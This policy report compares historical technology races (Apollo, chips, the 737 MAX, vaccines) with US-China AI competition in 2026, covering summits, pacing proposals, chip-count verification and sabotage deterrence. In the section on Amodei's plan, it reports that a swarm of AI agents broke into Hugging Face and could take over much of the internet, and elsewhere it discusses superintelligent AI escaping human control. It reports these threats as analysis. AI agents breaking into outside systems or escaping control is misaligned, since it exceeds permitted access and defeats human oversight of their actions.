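President Kennedy announced in May 1961 that Americans would land on the moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union was ahead in space at the time. It had sent the first person into space the previous month and had more powerful rockets. But Soviet leaders didn't approve their own landing programme until August 1964, and it never succeeded. All four test launches of their moon rocket failed.

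The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the prices of the time, and in 1966 NASA spent more than 4% of the federal budget. Congress would probably not have paid that much, that fast, without a Soviet rival. Civilians also benefited, because in the early 1960s Apollo bought more than half of America's integrated circuits (early computer chips), which helped manufacturers make them cheaper and more reliable. Weather and communications satellites, which the programme's supporters sometimes credit to it, began separately.

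On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch pad rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's review board found damaged or vulnerable wiring, and a lot of flammable material in a cabin filled with high-pressure pure oxygen. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. The rocket held no fuel, so managers hadn't classed the test as hazardous and no emergency team was ready. NASA had probably become overconfident after using pure oxygen on earlier spacecraft without a fire. The schedule was also tight, and a NASA review in 1965 had already criticised the contractor's delays and quality.

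Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachutes failed. Uncrewed versions had failed in three tests. One destroyed itself during its return, another's rocket caught fire on the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole burned in it. Soviet leaders wanted a success after two years without a crewed flight, and managers launched despite the failed tests.

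After the fatal Apollo 1 fire, NASA spent 20 months redesigning the spacecraft before it sent up a crew. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards within seconds and removed much of the flammable material. Americans still reached the moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. Optimists can cite the landing and sceptics the earlier deaths, but the delay is useful evidence for both because the United States paused to make its spacecraft safer and still won the race. However, it had a large budget, and its rival was in serious difficulty.

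The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty during the space race, on the day of the Apollo fire. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the moon, and neither superpower had to slow its space program to comply.

The moon race had an obvious finish line, and the people at greatest risk were volunteers. The public would bear much of the risk of an AI disaster without having chosen to.

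### Chips in the 1980s

American companies dominated the chip industry until Japanese ones, with government help, began to make better and cheaper memory chips. Intel gave up that business in 1985. By 1986 Japan sold more semiconductors than the United States, and by 1988 it had about half the world market. A Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that the American military could come to depend on foreign chips.

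The US government responded with a 1984 law that reduced the penalties companies could face under competition law for joint research. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market. The next year 14 American companies set up SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve manufacturing, with about $100 million a year from the federal government.

The United States regained first place in the chip market in 1993, and Japan's share has since fallen to about a tenth. SEMATECH's contribution is uncertain. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that its members cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year, which suggests that they stopped duplicating one another's work. But American companies recovered largely by moving to other products, especially processors for personal computers. South Korean companies took much of the memory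 business, and Japan's economy stagnated after 1990.

Japanese competition gave computer users better and cheaper memory, which supports the view that competition helps. The 1986 agreement partly undid this by raising memory prices for American computer makers. The US did fall behind in memory chips, as feared, but the gap didn't last and the US didn't lose the rest of the chip industry. This weakens claims that a Chinese lead in AI models or adoption would be permanent.

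The chip rivalry with Japan offers little evidence about safety. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s found more miscarriages among women who worked with certain solvents in American chip factories, and the industry phased those solvents out. There is no clear evidence that fear of Japan delayed the phase-out. A frontier AI model can also endanger people who never use it, which a faulty memory chip rarely does. The relaxed competition rules were a form of deregulation in response to Japan, and they seem to have done no great harm. They made it easier for companies to cooperate without removing any protections for the public.

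### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, an airliner with new engines that would burn about 15% less fuel. By the following summer it had more than 1,000 orders, and American Airlines, long loyal to Boeing, had agreed to buy Airbus planes too. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead. Competition therefore gave airlines a more efficient Boeing plane sooner, but it may have kept Boeing from developing a better one.

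The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled in certain conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives traces how it became dangerous:

1. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the new plane without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required such training.
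2. Boeing therefore played down MCAS to regulators and left it out of pilots' manuals.
3. During testing it gave the software much more power over the tail, but let a single sensor set it off.
4. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Key FAA officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become.

In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who certified planes on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

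This is the strongest of the six cases for the sceptics, because the committee could trace the deaths through named decisions to competitive pressure. It also shows how rules can weaken without anyone repealing them, since the regulator kept its powers but relied on the company to tell it what to look at. Congress passed a law extending delegation further three weeks before the first crash, and in December 2020 it passed another that tightened the FAA's control.

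Optimists can answer that Airbus faced the same competition without such a disaster, so Boeing's management and old design must explain a lot. The crashes also cost Boeing about $20 billion and grounded the plane for 20 months. Boeing would have had good reason to take more care if it had foreseen these losses, but it didn't. Frontier AI developers largely test their own models, much as Boeing tested its own planes. They have no equivalent of the FAA, which had the power to ground the plane, though it used that power only after governments abroad had acted.

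### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year.

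Covid-19 vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping steps that are normally done in sequence, and decades of earlier research also helped. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, started with about $10 billion. It backed several kinds of vaccine and paid to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. If a vaccine had failed, taxpayers would have lost money, but no patient would have received it. Pfizer and BioNTech took no American money for development, though the German government granted BioNTech up to €375 million. The American government also agreed to buy 100 million doses from them if the vaccine was approved.

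The trials remained large. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and Moderna 30,000. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election, but in September the heads of nine companies promised not to seek approval without results from large trials. In October the US drug regulator asked for at least two months of safety data on half the participants, which made approval before the election practically impossible.

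In August 2020 Russia approved a Covid-19 vaccine that researchers had tested on only 76 people, and named it Sputnik V. Later trials indicated that it worked, so the gamble may have succeeded medically, but many Russians didn't trust the vaccine and the country's vaccination rate stayed low.

Even the large trials missed some rare side effects. In April 2021 American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after finding six cases of unusual blood clots among nearly 7 million people. No trial of 40,000 people could have reliably detected a risk of one in a million. Products tested before release therefore still need monitoring afterwards, and someone needs the power to stop sales.

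Both sides can use the vaccine case. Optimists point out that companies and governments moved remarkably fast, and American law also protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. Sceptics point out that regulators could still refuse approval, and that every company knew this. The two claims are compatible, because developers saved time by risking money and kept the tests that protected patients. The comparison with AI is limited, because vaccine developers had a well-established way to measure safety, while no test for a frontier model is as trustworthy as a large clinical trial. People could also count the lives lost with each month of delay in a vaccine.

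### The cases compared

| Race | Did rivalry speed up the technology? | Was the feared gap real? | Did safety suffer? | What rules followed? | Which side can cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes | No: forecast of 17 German ships, actual number 9 | Yes, in battle | A treaty in 1922, after a war | Sceptics |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Not for ICBMs | Yes: Windscale and Kyshtym | A partial test ban in 1963, after fallout and the Cuban crisis | Mostly sceptics |
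| The moon | Yes | Yes in 1961, but it closed | Yes: four deaths in 1967 | A redesign after the fire, and a separate space treaty | Both |
| Chips | Probably | Yes, for some years | No clear link to rivalry | A trade agreement and looser competition rules | Mostly optimists |
| 737 MAX | Yes, modestly | Yes: over 1,000 Airbus orders | Yes: 346 deaths | A stricter law in 2020, after two crashes | Sceptics |
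| Covid-19 vaccines | Partly; public money mattered more | Russia approved first, with little testing | Little where large trials continued | Existing rules mostly held | Both |

Rivalry sped up the technology to some degree in every case, which supports the optimists' first claim. The cases give less support to their claim that rules would forfeit the gain, because NASA's long pause and the vaccine trials were both compatible with great speed. The sceptics' claim about safety fits the cases where managers had a deadline and could decide for themselves what counted as safe enough. It fits poorly for chips, which posed little danger to outsiders, and for most vaccines, which had an independent regulator.

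The fear of being behind was justified in the commercial races, where orders and sales were public, but exaggerated in the two military races, where governments relied on intelligence. Binding safety rules usually came after people had died.

### Why famous races are a poor sample

People remember races because something dramatic happened. The Anglo-German naval race is famous partly because a world war followed it. Argentina, Brazil and Chile also competed to buy dreadnoughts at about that time, but few people outside South America have heard of their race, because no war followed.

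Paul Diehl, a political scientist who has reviewed Richardson's work, criticises him for concentrating on spending before wars that had already happened, especially the two world wars. When Richardson looked more widely, he found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he thought they might have missed some races.

Even a complete count of those wars wouldn't show how dangerous arms races are, because it leaves out the races that ended peacefully. Ten races followed by war would be half of the total if there were 20 races in that period, but only 5% if there were 200. Later researchers have tried to correct this by including races without wars and wars without races, but they still disagree about whether arms races make war more likely.

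The record of technology races has the same bias, which can make racing look more or less dangerous than it is. People remember Apollo because it succeeded and the 737 MAX because it crashed. Many companies have rushed out a product to match a competitor without hurting anyone, and those cases were never investigated. Other rushed products may have caused harm that nobody traced to haste. The Kyshtym explosion was almost unknown for two decades, so a historian writing in 1970 would have judged the nuclear race safer than it was.

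A fair test would compare accident rates in rivalries with those in similar projects that had no rival, using a list of rivalries drawn up before anyone knew the results. Nobody appears to have done this for the technologies that most resemble AI. The six cases can therefore show how rivalry leads to accidents or progress, but not how often it does.

The historical record is also biased because it includes only races that people survived; no one would be left to record a race that killed everyone. This bias may make very large risks look smaller than they are. Rendall and colleagues observe that because no nuclear war has happened, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever.

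### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Richardson's model assumes that each additional weapon adds no more advantage than the last. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, whom Smith cites, argued that the model fails for technologies with increasing returns, where being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. Such a race can settle at more than one level, so an agreement might move both sides from a high level of arms to a low one. The leader would also become more dominant in its chosen technology, which gives weaker rivals a reason to turn to other methods, such as terrorism. If AI systems come to speed up AI research, the increasing-returns model may be a better guide to AI competition than the naval race.

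Rivalry can also coexist with trade. Diehl points out that Richardson intended his variables to measure threats minus cooperation, although later users of the model often forget to subtract cooperation. The United States and China trade far more with each other than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did, so comparisons with the Cold War may exaggerate their hostility. But trade between the two European alliances was growing before 1914 and didn't prevent the war, which is a reason not to rely on trade for safety.

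AI is also both a weapon and a product. A government could cut its missile force without making its hospitals or factories less productive, but limits on frontier models might deprive civilians of substantial benefits. However, a country that wants to sell its AI abroad has a commercial reason to make it trustworthy, which no missile builder had.

Rendall and colleagues see the risk of losing control as the most important difference between AI and past arms races. They regard the dangers of falling behind a rival and of starting a war as familiar from those races, but no battleship or missile could pursue a goal of its own. Dreadnoughts mostly endangered their crews and their enemies, and the worst accidents of 1957 contaminated a region. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, the harm could be worldwide and permanent. The usual pattern of making rules after a disaster would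 then be no use.

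## Whether the two countries could slow down together

People who argue for racing on security grounds assume that China will not slow down if the United States does. China may well keep going if the United States slows down alone, since few governments give up an advantage without getting something in return. But a joint slowdown could still be possible, because China might accept an agreement that bound both countries. Nobody has tested whether it would, because none of the terms the two governments have announced limits how fast either may develop AI.

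### What Chinese officials and experts say

When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes a similar appeal at the White House in September. But keeping AI under human control doesn't require slower development, since a government could insist that people can always switch a system off and still build the next one as fast as possible.

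In September, after the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected the idea. He said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, Qi reports.

The experts Qi quoted were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies talk about slowing down to put pressure on China and stop it from closing the gap. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking but wanted the major economies to coordinate. A state newspaper chose these experts, and none of them builds AI systems, so their remarks are better evidence of the suspicion an American negotiator would meet than of what Beijing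 would eventually accept.

### What China does

China doesn't appear to be holding back on AI. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Xi spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in everything from chips to models.

However, China is not developing AI as fast as it could. Its companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips that the US now lets them buy, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the chips to develop its own industry. This suggests that the Chinese government will accept slower progress for something it values, though here its aim was independence from American suppliers, not safety.

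China also has the means to restrain its developers. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. He thinks officials could easily adapt their existing pre-release reviews to test for dangerous capabilities. These controls don't slow development, but a government that has them could probably enforce a limit on the speed of development if it agreed to one.

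### What the leaders agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). A governance centre at Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the meeting had at least made AI a more practical subject for talks between the two governments.

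Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced two results of the September summit in Washington: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. By the Shenzhen meeting, they had agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

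On 20 November, the day after that meeting, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase covers any military decision and the second only major actions, and nobody has published a text settling which applies. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

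The leaders could agree on a written statement when they wanted to. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, the United States, China and Russia issued a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) claims that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", but it cites no official document. The published Chinese account mentions coordination and human control. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's analysis *Warm embrace, fragile truce* was written just after the summit. Trump referred to "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

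In Shenzhen the day before, Trump had opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to a worldwide regulator but would accept a bargain with Xi. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump would probably reject a limit on the speed of development on those grounds. At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he also repeated that whoever wins AI wins.

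Washington issued its new rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Yet China's account of the summit does not mention chips. Keeping that dispute out of the safety talks may help the talks survive, but chips largely determine how fast each country can develop AI. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

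### Amodei's plan

The best-known American proposal for slowing down is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

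His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
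3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the democracies' lead limits how much they can slow down before the third step. He therefore wants Washington to withhold advanced chips from China and prevent smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

But the same measures may make the third step harder, because China would be more likely to see an offer to slow down together as a plan to keep it behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage Amodei wants. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, which discusses Amodei's earlier proposals, argues that a closed group of countries will struggle with verification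 and legitimacy. Its members would have no right to inspect a country they had shut out.

Chip controls can also be a bargaining tool. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. On this view, controls help only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, because China would gain nothing by agreeing if they were permanent.

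### Who would stay ahead

"Slowing down together" can mean several different deals. Suppose each country now advances one step a month and the United States is seven steps ahead. Leaving aside what China gains by copying, three possible agreements would work like this:

| Agreement | What happens to the American lead | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries halve their speed | It stays at seven steps, which China would now need 14 months to cover | China stays behind for longer |
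| Neither may go beyond America's present level | It disappears after seven months | The United States gives up its lead |
| The United States halves its speed until the lead is three steps, then both go at half speed | It shrinks for eight months and then holds | Each side gives up something |

Equal cuts in speed would therefore not affect the two countries equally, and neither would a common ceiling on model capability. Washington might tolerate a smaller lead in models if, as Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. The United States could then let China draw level under a ceiling and pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed. Chinese negotiators could see this too, so they might not accept a limit on models that did not also address the gap in chips.

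China would also have to believe that an American promise would last. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. One economist told CNA that the midterm elections had already made it harder for Trump to keep his promises.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement to slow down would need a limit that both sides can measure. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so the best substitute is to count chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and the large data centres that house them need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide.

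Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If one advanced chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. It would take 3,000 hidden chips more than two and a half years. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small sites without much harm, but they would have to find a large one.

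The limit would weaken as methods improved. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after two years those 3,000 hidden chips could match the original run in about three and a half months. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. They would also have to cover the chips that run AI systems doing research, because a cap on training alone would leave out the automation that worries Amodei most.

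Inspectors would need to know what the declared chips were doing. Under a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check that the results matched. Other inspectors would trace chips from the factory so that none went missing. Such a system would have to protect trade and military secrets, and rivals would have to trust the recording hardware.

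The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could learn much more than chip records show, but neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading companies. Like the 1963 test ban, a first AI agreement might cover only what each side can detect from outside, such as very large data centres.

Finally, each country would need a punishment for cheating that outweighed what the cheater had gained. The United States could cut off chips. China could restrict rare earths, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Both sides therefore have some leverage, but they already use the same threats in trade disputes. For instance, if China had already withheld rare earths over tariffs, it would have less to threaten the United States with for breaking an AI agreement.

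MacCarthy proposes safety testing, which would be easier than limiting the pace of AI development. A neutral body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and auditors would test models against those standards before release. American hosting companies would have to check that foreign open-weight models had passed. Each country could enforce the rules in its own market without inspecting the other's data centres. But a test before release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI.

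### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither side trusts inspections, each might try to restrain the other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A state that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

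The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because sabotage must come before the rival's project succeeds, whereas a country can wait to retaliate for a nuclear attack until it is sure that one has happened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments reduce the risk of escalation by making clear what they would attack and building data centres away from cities.

The main objection to this kind of deterrence is that nobody knows where the line is or how to tell when a rival has crossed it. From outside, a data centre running an AI that improves itself may look like one running a chatbot for customers. The United States misjudged the number of Soviet missile launchers during the missile gap, and launchers are easier to recognise than a breakthrough in software. A government that waits for proof may act too late for its threat to deter anyone, but if it acts on suspicion, it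 may attack an ordinary commercial project in a country with nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the idea can answer that a government doesn't need certainty to be afraid of sabotage, and that AI companies are still easy to spy on. But most people who worry about China, including Amodei and Aschenbrenner, want those companies to become much more secure. Security that kept Chinese spies from stealing a model would also keep them from seeing whether an American project was harmless, so Beijing would have to guess unless Washington let inspectors in.
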